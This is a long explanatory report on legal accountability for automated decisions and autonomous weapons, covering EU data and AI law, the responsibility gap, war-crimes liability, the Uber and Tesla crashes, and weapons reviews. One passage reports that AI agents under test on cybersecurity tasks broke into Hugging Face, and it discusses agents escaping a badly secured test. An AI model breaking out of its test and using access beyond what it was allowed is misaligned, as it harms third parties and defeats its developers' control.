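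Uber has appealed. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber says it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022 and that people now review suspensions. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

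The fine equals 1.85 per cent of Uber's turnover in 2025, which gives other companies a strong reason to check their own systems. It does less for the drivers, who do not receive the money and have to claim any compensation for lost income separately.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 gives people rights once a decision affects them. The EU's 2024 AI Act also regulates how companies design and staff their AI systems. Its "high-risk" category includes software that assesses creditworthiness, screens job applicants, helps decide on public benefits or predicts whether someone will reoffend.

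Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

An organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties cover much of what the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked. But they do not specify how many errors an overseer should catch, and experiments suggest that people may follow a machine even when they know it is fallible. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail.

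The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this double check if they consider it disproportionate, although these are the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a false match. Two people who compare the same blurred photograph may also make the same mistake.

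Article 86 gives people a right to have the organisation that used an AI system explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22, it also covers decision-support systems, where a human makes the decision with the help of the software's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

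Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU adopted an amendment to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendment, in force since July, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, recruitment and benefits. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the aim as simplifying the Act while preserving protections for health, safety and fundamental rights.

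Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the definition of high-risk systems in the postponed part. Someone whose bank turned her down in December 2026 could therefore hardly rely on it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the duty to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them was also postponed.

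The Act does not cover systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a border agency used an army's vehicle-recognition program to count lorries, the Act would apply because that use is civilian. The exclusion is justified in the preamble partly on the ground that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force. European bank customers currently have a clearer right to an explanation than the families of people killed by autonomous weapons.

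### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new wording would have set out when automated decisions are allowed instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. The proposal also said an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under the present text, by contrast, a court might reason that banks do not need software to decide on loans, because their employees did so for centuries.

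The member states resisted the change. A draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop it, and *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed that draft. A later draft restated the right in its preamble, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

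The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes to the rules on research, cookies and sensitive data, but none to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies, though negotiators could reopen its wording.

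The Council's position could also affect explanations. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that companies could treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show abusive intent, for example through numerous similar requests meant only to cause harm. This should have little effect on a single loan applicant, but a campaign group that helps hundreds of drivers request their data might have to prove that it is not trying to damage the company.

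### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €5,000. A credit agency gives her a score of 62, and the bank's software, which requires 70, refuses her within seconds. The agency's file on her includes an unpaid bill that belongs to someone with the same name. The table shows what she can demand under the GDPR.

| What she can demand | From whom | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
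| To know whether the decision was automated | The bank | The bank says that an employee decided |
| Her data, and correction of any mistakes | The bank and the agency | She has to notice the mistake |
| An explanation of the score | The agency, if the bank relied strongly on it | The agency claims a trade secret, so an authority or court must decide |
| A person to reconsider the refusal | The bank | The reviewer looks at the same score and agrees with it |
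| An order or compensation | A data protection authority or a court | The case takes years |

The bank and the agency normally have one month to answer, and can take two more if a request is complex. If she spots the unpaid bill and proves it is not hers, the agency must correct its records. Her score may then rise above 70, and the bank may approve a new application. The law works best in a case like this because she can show that a particular fact is wrong.

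Now suppose all her data are correct, and she scored 62 because she has moved house three times in two years. She learns from the explanation why the bank refused, and she can point out that she moved for work and has never missed a payment. Under the GDPR, the bank must consider her argument but may refuse her again.

If a bank employee instead glanced at her file for ten seconds before refusing, she would have to argue that the review was a token one, although only the bank knows how long it took. A newer EU law on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, helps her by giving applicants a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person also took part. The lender must tell rejected applicants about these rights. Because the law is a directive, she depends on how her own country has put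 it into effect.

### Laws that name the person who decides

Some laws specify who must make a decision instead of requiring sufficient human involvement. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to decide that treatment is not medically necessary. This person must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the circumstances of the case. Health insurers may use software to help, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

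Insurers can still let software approve treatment, so the law reserves people's limited time for reviewing denials, where a mistake would leave a patient without care. A similar rule for weapons would require a human decision to attack but not to hold fire.

Even a doctor can sign off on a decision without considering it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said that its software was a simple tool for matching codes. Nobody could consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so the Californian law would forbid reviewing medical necessity that quickly. Regulators would need records of what the doctors looked at, and for how long, to enforce the law.

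California's privacy regulator has taken a similar approach to other important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing and loans. Under rules that apply from January 2027, a human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are easier to test than a general demand for "meaningful" involvement, since an inspector could ask what other information the reviewer had.

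According to Rijo, Britain loosened its rules in February 2026, when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act permits significant automated decisions as long as companies provide safeguards, but decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. People must still be able to learn about a decision, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation.

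The difference from EU law may be small for a loan applicant, because an EU bank can often rely on the contract exception. The difference matters more for a company that has no contract with the person, such as a credit agency. In the EU, the agency must qualify for an exception before it makes an automated decision, while in Britain it mainly has to provide the safeguards.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, Americans who are refused credit are entitled to the specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. American courts have demanded less where someone's liberty is at stake. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a six-year prison sentence for Eric Loomis, although the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose formula was secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the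 sentence. The judge had given other reasons, so Loomis knew why he was going to prison, but he could not examine how the program had weighed the facts about him. A European who is refused a phone contract now has a stronger right to that information.

### Police robots

Review after the event cannot help someone the police have killed. Some police forces own robots that can carry explosives, and in July 2016 officers in Dallas used one to kill a gunman who had shot dead five of their colleagues. They attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards him by remote control and detonated the charge. The robot was not an autonomous weapon, because people chose the target and when to detonate.

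In November 2022 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let the police use human-controlled robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work. They reversed the decision a week later, after protests. North Dakota prohibits lethal weapons on police drones, however much control the operator has, but the ban does not cover ground robots.

General rules on deadly force are the main legal obstacle to a police robot that decides by itself whether to kill. In the United States, officers may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to believe that he threatens death or serious injury. The European Convention on Human Rights permits deadly force only when it is absolutely necessary. Courts usually examine what the officer at the scene knew and believed. With an autonomous robot, they would have to ask whether the officer who sent it could have known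 beforehand that killing would be necessary, which would be very hard to show. The AI Act applies to ordinary policing, but its list of high-risk police uses, which includes lie detectors and crime prediction, does not mention armed robots.

### How often people use these rights and win

There seems to be no official count of how many Europeans ask for human review of an automated decision, or how many succeed. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, based a study of the GDPR's rules on more than 70 court judgments, regulators' decisions and official guidance documents. That is few for a law covering hundreds of millions of people, but it leaves out disputes that companies settled quietly, and people cannot contest a decision if they don't know software made it.

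Better figures are available for American health insurance, although they include decisions by people as well as software. KFF, a health policy research group, studied requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans use. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed denials.

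About 300,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while some 2.8 million denials went unchallenged. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so the unchallenged denials were probably wrong less often. But even if only one in ten of them was wrong, insurers wrongly denied about 280,000 requests and never corrected the mistake. A right to human review after a complaint does not help patients who never complain. A rule like California's does cover them, because it requires a qualified person to examine every denial before the insurer issues it.

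## Who answers when an autonomous system does wrong

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for treatment knows which company to complain to. But when an autonomous weapon kills someone by mistake, the relatives may find that many people contributed to the death and that each has a reasonable defence. The engineers might have tested the software and the commander might have followed the manual, but the weapon still did something that neither expected. The 2019 panel feared that people would use machines to evade responsibility. The philosophers who described the responsibility gap feared that there could be nobody to hold responsible even if everyone involved was honest and careful.

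### The argument in steps

Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary product, the instructions divide that control between user and maker. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

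A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division of responsibility. Matthias imagined a Mars rover that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross and uses those records to steer. If it drives into a hole, the operator can say he gave no such command, and the programmer can say the software worked correctly and the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so they cannot improve without making mistakes. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a growing gap in responsibility.

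Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps to avoid the cost of guarding them. His argument runs:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin, and their relatives cannot learn who killed them or why.
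2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the weapon makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because she did not control the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility implies that punishment would make sense, and a machine cannot suffer.
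5. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow accepted that a future machine might suffer in a way that moved people to pity or remorse. But such a machine would be a moral person, and an army would gain little by sending it to die in place of a soldier.

He thought the responsibility gap would open only as machines came to make decisions in a stronger sense than the autonomous weapons of 2007 did. He compared those weapons to long-range artillery, where shells sometimes land off target and the officer who ordered the firing is responsible.

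### Testing the steps

Sparrow accepted that nobody could justly be blamed for some accidents in war, but he rejected a kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller deny even this weaker version of his opening premise, arguing that respect for the enemy does not require an individual to be responsible for every person killed in a war. In civilian engineering, if a bridge that meets a sensible standard collapses in an unprecedented flood, people may die without anyone being at fault, but if it collapses in an ordinary wind, somebody probably is. A government could similarly set a maximum error rate for a weapon and be held accountable for approving one that exceeded it.

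A gap in responsibility might also be acceptable if fewer people died. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers would wrongly kill ten people, with someone to blame each time, while machines would wrongly kill four, with nobody to blame. The relatives of those four would have a real grievance, but it would be harder to justify six more deaths just to have someone to blame. This comparison assumes that the machines' record would stay good. It might not, because an army that never answers for its weapons' mistakes has less reason to correct them, and Sparrow warned that armies would behave far worse if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes.

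The step about programmers is weaker than it looks, because engineers decide whether a weapon keeps learning after delivery. If they freeze the software before testing, its behaviour may still surprise them, but learning will not change it after the tests. They can answer for the choice to let it learn in combat.

Most of the disagreement is about the commander. People blame a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even though he does not control whom it bites. A commander who sends a weapon she cannot predict to a place full of civilians seems to be in the same position. Sparrow replied that blaming her risks punishing her unfairly for the machine's decision. It would be unfair to convict her of murdering the people the machine chose to attack, but she can fairly be held responsible for endangering civilians by sending it.

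Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports this distinction. He thought that such children, like some future machines, are too independent for their commander to control but have too little moral understanding to bear the blame themselves. But in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, and the prosecutors did not have to prove that he controlled each shot a child fired.

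*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* contends that Sparrow's argument relies on an incoherent middle category, a weapon that is enough of an agent to relieve its commander of responsibility but not enough of one to bear any. There is certainly a tension in that description. In any case, a drone that matches pictures of trucks is much closer to artillery than to Sparrow's vengeful aircraft.

A careful commander who uses a well-tested autonomous weapon cannot be blamed for recklessness if it kills the wrong people. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, which they call a "blank check". The victims' relatives would then know who is responsible, and a minister could be obliged to resign or a ministry to pay compensation. But agreeing to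 take responsibility does not make someone guilty of a killing, and an army might pass that responsibility down to someone too junior to refuse it.

Responsibility can also be shared among people who each did a little wrong. The testers may have skipped testing in snow, the buyers may have ignored a warning, and the commander may have drawn the search area too wide. Large organisations caused deaths this way long before autonomous weapons existed. At Minab, too, no single person's mistake fully explains why the missile hit a school.

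Such cases show that the responsibility gap is not unique to machines. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several problems that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers, including who deserves blame, who must explain a decision to the public, and who has a duty to prevent harm. A public inquiry can explain a death even if nobody deserves punishment for it, and a ministry can still have a duty to prevent similar deaths.

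### The ambulance and the criminal courts

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to search the countryside for military trucks. She knows it did well in tests, looks at that morning's images and limits the flight to one hour. The drone matches an ambulance to its target profile and fires, killing the driver, a nurse and two patients.

Deliberately attacking an ambulance that displays the red cross is a war crime. Causing the deaths is not enough for a conviction, because a prosecutor must also connect the accused to the attack through intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains. A conviction therefore depends on what people knew and did beforehand, as the table shows. The table largely follows the cases in *War Torts* (2016), an article by the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof.

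| What happened before the strike | Who could face a war-crimes trial |
|---|---|
| An engineer programmed the drone to attack ambulances | The engineer |
| The commander knew that the drone could not tell ambulances from army trucks, and sent it over a town anyway | The commander, in a court that accepts recklessness |
| The commander learned that her staff planned to use the drone against ambulances, and did nothing | The staff, and the commander for failing to stop them |
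| Everyone took reasonable care and the drone made a mistake | Nobody |

International courts differ on whether recklessness is enough to convict. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted people who had accepted the possibility of a crime without being certain of it. The International Criminal Court normally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or was "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Its judges have read that phrase as requiring virtual certainty.

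The stricter test works poorly for a weapon with a known error rate. If one drone flight in ten hits a civilian vehicle and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake over 50 flights is more than 99 per cent. A commander who orders all 50 can be almost sure that one will happen. But a prosecutor normally has to prove her state of mind about a particular attack, and the risk before each flight was only 10 per cent, which is not virtual certainty. A court that accepts recklessness could convict her for taking that risk if she had no good reason to.

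Prosecutors can also use command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they fail to prevent or punish. It requires that a subordinate committed a crime, that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, and that the superior had information that gave them reason to know of the crime. The drone doesn't meet the first requirement, because it has no intentions and so cannot commit a crime, and no one can punish it. The doctrine still applies to a commander who ignores crimes her human staff commit with the drone.

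If investigators tell the commander what happened to the first ambulance and she launches the same drone over the same roads the next day, she can no longer say that a repeat of the mistake was unforeseeable. She might then be directly liable for recklessness. The gap in criminal liability is therefore widest for a new weapon's early mistakes, and it narrows if somebody investigates them.

An army can discipline an officer for negligence without a war-crimes trial. The International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that culpable negligence should lead at least to disciplinary action. Crootof opposed expanding war crimes to cover such cases, because a criminal conviction implies moral guilt. Human Rights Watch (2015) considered the accountability gap a serious failing of the weapons themselves. It argued that punishing individuals deters others and assures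 victims that someone has answered for their suffering, and that neither criminal nor civil law could guarantee this.

### Making the state pay

A state can owe compensation without having a guilty mind. It is responsible for violations of the law of war by its armed forces, and Crootof argues that a state that fields an autonomous weapon is responsible whether lawyers compare the weapon to a rifle or to a soldier. If the strike on the ambulance broke the law, the state must make full reparation.

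The family would have difficulty proving that the strike was unlawful. If the army took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the vehicle was a military truck, the strike may have been a lawful mistake, for which the state owes nothing. Crootof's later *War Torts* (2022) describes this as a gap built into the law of armed conflict, because civilians have no claim for unintended harm from lawful attacks, no matter how many of them are killed.

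Even if the family has a good case, there may be no court that can hear it. Individuals cannot sue at the International Court of Justice, so their government would have to act for them, and the court can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. As of 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted that jurisdiction as generally compulsory, but China, France, Russia and the United States had not.

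After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran sued the United States, which disputed the court's jurisdiction. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the deaths, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. The Navy never publicly punished anyone, and the families got money because their government had pursued the case.

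In 2016, Crootof proposed treating such events as "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. States would pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone had been careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, and many countries apply it to keeping dangerous animals or using explosives. Crootof thought it suited autonomous weapons because a victim could almost never prove which engineer or officer had made a mistake.

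Strict liability also gives an army a reason to consider how often it uses a weapon. In the earlier example, an army with more accurate weapons attacked so much more often that its wrongful attacks doubled. Strict liability would double what the army owed, while under a negligence rule it might owe nothing because each attack met a reasonable standard of care.

She suggested that a special tribunal could hear the claims, and that independent lawyers could bring them when governments would not. The 2022 article extends the idea to lawful harm, which would help the family if the strike on the ambulance was a reasonable mistake.

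States have little reason to agree to this. Crootof pointed to environmental law, where governments have negotiated more than a dozen civil liability treaties, but few of the treaties have entered into force. She hoped that states would accept a duty to pay if it did not accuse them of a crime, and noted that the United States had voluntarily paid about $32 million to civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and early 2007. Those payments cost little and created no duty to make others. A rich country might also treat compensation as part of the cost of using a convenient weapon. War torts would give the family money and an official finding, but they would do little to satisfy anyone who agrees with Sparrow that a particular person must answer for each death.

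### Suing the maker

Families of the people on the Iranian airliner also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed their claims in 1992. American law bars claims against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that the same reasoning protected the companies. The ambulance family would probably face the same obstacle in an American court.

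Makers of civilian products have much less protection. A new EU directive on product liability covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985. As before, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The main changes for autonomous systems are that:

- software, including AI, counts as a product;
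- courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective;
- a maker that still controls a product through software updates can be liable for defects that appear after the sale;
- a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses;
- a court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

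For civil claims, these rules close much of the gap that Matthias described. The maker of a learning robot that runs into a child cannot escape liability merely by saying that the robot learned the behaviour after it left the factory. But the maker can usually still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone wrongly refused a loan by software. The ambulance family would first have to persuade a European court that the directive applies to a weapon an army used in war.

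### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, described the opposite of a responsibility gap, in which people blame someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest operator.

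One of her main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much water remained near the core, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the pumps that would have helped. Early headlines blamed human error. Investigators also found a badly designed control room and managers who had cut corners on maintenance, but the belief that the operators were to blame persisted.

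American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does much of the flying. Elish argued that this division of work prepares pilots badly for emergencies, when they must take over with skills that have faded while the autopilot flew.

Elish did not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the courts focused on its maker. The operators were hard to blame because the machine's display had shown that the dose was not delivered. Elish's evidence is a small set of well-known accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press. It shows how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often. She was also writing about public perceptions, not legal liability.

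#### The Uber crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. According to the official American investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the safety driver when a collision was imminent, and had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until about a second before the crash.

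Within days, Elish noted, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. A year later a prosecutor in a neighbouring county found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and, the law firm Jones Day (2019) reported, gave no further explanation. The case had gone to her because the local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

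Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages while the show played on another phone, and that Uber should not have put her in the car without a second employee.

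Elish's idea fits this outcome only in part. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, and named her distraction as the probable cause. But it also described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of watching a machine that nearly always works, and found that Uber had done too little to guard against them. It was fair to blame Vasquez for looking away, but the company that had made her the only safeguard faced no criminal consequences.

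#### The Tesla verdict in Florida

A civil jury divided responsibility differently in August 2025. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside their parked car when the Tesla hit it. The crash killed Benavides and badly injured Angulo.

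The jurors found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the fatal 2019 crash. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that they ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, the driver, had settled separately. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do. Tesla put all the blame on McGee and said that carmakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers.

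A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, but Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that Tesla was still asking an appeals court in November to overturn it.

Vasquez and McGee both looked away from the road while relying on a car's software, but a court held the company partly responsible only in the Florida case. Much of the difference arises because one case was criminal and the other civil. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt and can decline to charge a company. In a civil case, the victims decide whom to sue, and a jury can divide responsibility by percentage. Herzberg's family could have sought a similar verdict against Uber, but settled. Civil courts therefore seem better at avoiding moral crumple zones, if the victims can sue the company and do not settle.

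#### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. There was no equivalent of a driver to blame. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Matthias thought the makers of learning machines would be unable to foresee what their machines would do. OpenAI could hardly have predicted each step that hundreds of agents took. But California's argument concerns a general kind of harm, that capable hacking agents might escape a badly secured test. Similarly, a zoo that leaves a gate open can foresee that a tiger might escape, even if it cannot predict where the tiger will go. If the court accepts that reasoning, developers will find it harder to use their systems' unpredictability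 as a defence, at least when they knew about it beforehand.

### The Geneva clause on accountability

The GGE on LAWS addressed this question in Box V, the fifth part of its December 2025 draft. Under the box's opening paragraph, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons because responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines".

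Under the clause, an officer could not answer a charge by saying that the drone made the decision, and a government could not deny responsibility for the drone's conduct by treating it as an independent actor. The draft also applies the principle to the weapon's whole life cycle, so engineers and buyers cannot assume that only the commander will be held responsible.

But a rule that responsibility cannot pass to the machine does not ensure that a human is responsible. The paragraph makes people responsible for "their decisions", in accordance with existing international law. In the ambulance case, the commander decided to launch a well-tested drone over roads she had checked. If that decision was lawful, she can accept full responsibility for it without anyone being liable for the four deaths.

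Box V also requires states to ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. This would prevent an army from fielding a weapon that no specific person commands. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent or recklessness to convict anyone of a war crime. The draft adds that states "should" provide clear interfaces, instructions and training. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed these measures because people who understand a weapon can exercise real control over it. The measures would also make it harder for a commander to plead ignorance. The tracing condition similarly requires someone to understand the system beforehand.

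The draft offers less to the people harmed. It requires states to have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have violated the law of war, so the army or its government examines its own conduct. Box V does not mention compensation or a court, and it gives the ambulance driver's family no right to see what the investigators found.

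## Testing, records, audits and certification

An army can investigate a drone attack on an ambulance only if it kept records, and it is more likely to prevent one if it tested the drone properly beforehand. The 2019 panel also called for audits and certification. The nearest equivalent for weapons is a legal review each state carries out on its own purchases. Civilian systems have more standards and auditors, with mixed results.

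### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies to buyers as well as makers, so a country that imports a drone cannot rely solely on the exporter's opinion.

Each state decides who conducts the review. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry do it, while Sweden has a delegation that includes medical and technical experts. The United States never ratified the protocol, but since 1974 it has required its armed forces' lawyers to review new weapons.

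Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does with blinding lasers, and whether it would cause unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, this is mostly a question of accuracy, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. If a drone chooses its own targets, reviewers also need to know how well it can tell a truck from an ambulance, which lawyers cannot work out from a technical drawing. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, the United States recommended that reviewers use realistic tests to learn a weapon's likely effects in different settings.

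A review covers the weapon's normal, expected use, not every possible misuse. The reviewers may conclude that using the drone would be lawful over open country but not over a town. That conclusion protects people only if the commander is given it as a limit on where she may send the drone.

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but estimates from the past decade put the number with a known weapons review procedure at about 20. Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure or require states to publish anything, and no international body checks whether they comply. Some states may therefore review weapons without announcing it. Others buy most of their weapons abroad and have few lawyers or engineers to assess them. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine said in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none.

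The GGE on LAWS included legal reviews in its December 2025 draft, but said only that states "should" conduct them in addition to meeting their legal obligations. It also encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain thought this sharing was the clause's main value because it could build confidence in how other countries review their weapons. Australia had already convened three expert meetings for this purpose, the latest in Geneva in March 2025.

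A later version of the draft said that states "must" conduct reviews in accordance with their obligations under international law. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, objected to wording taken from Article 36. Before the group adopted its report, Türkiye stated for the UN record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. On that reading, the report does not require weapons reviews from states that had no prior duty to conduct them.

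### When the software changes

A rifle that passes a review will work in much the same way ten years later, but a drone's maker may replace its recognition software within months. The new version may confuse vehicles that the old one told apart.

The December draft called for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete "significant" because the word would allow overly permissive readings. By the final session the draft referred to "substantial" changes. Britain preferred "material", a term legal reviewers already use, and the chair adopted it on 3 September because he found "substantially" too ambiguous, according to a United Nations transcript. That afternoon the United States said it could not accept the subparagraph on modifications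 at all, although its own directive requires new tests after changes that alter how a weapon operates.

None of these adjectives makes clear how to treat a series of small changes. Suppose a drone attacks vehicles that score at least 75, and 20 updates each lower the threshold by one point. Each update may seem immaterial, but together they lower the threshold to 55. Reviewers would catch this if they compared each new version with the last one they had reviewed instead of with the previous update.

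Brazil reminded the group of an American suggestion to ask whether a modification substantially changes the circumstances in which people can lawfully use the weapon. This could also help, because an update that made the drone unreliable at night would then require a review even if its daytime performance had not changed. But the army has to test the new version at night to discover that problem, so it needs some tests before it can decide whether to hold a review.

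A weapon that learns during its missions is harder to review, because there may be no separate update to examine. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to reviews of cyber weapons for guidance, since those weapons also evolve after they are built. If engineers freeze the software during missions, they can retrain it at base and submit the result for review as a new version.

### What a clean test proves

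Suppose a drone has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of attacking an ambulance when it sees one. Testers show it an ambulance *n* times, under conditions that make each trial independent of the others, and it never attacks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives this rate, called the 95 per cent upper bound. It is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, but the table uses the exact formula.

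| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures possible at that rate in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | About 6,300 |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 100 |
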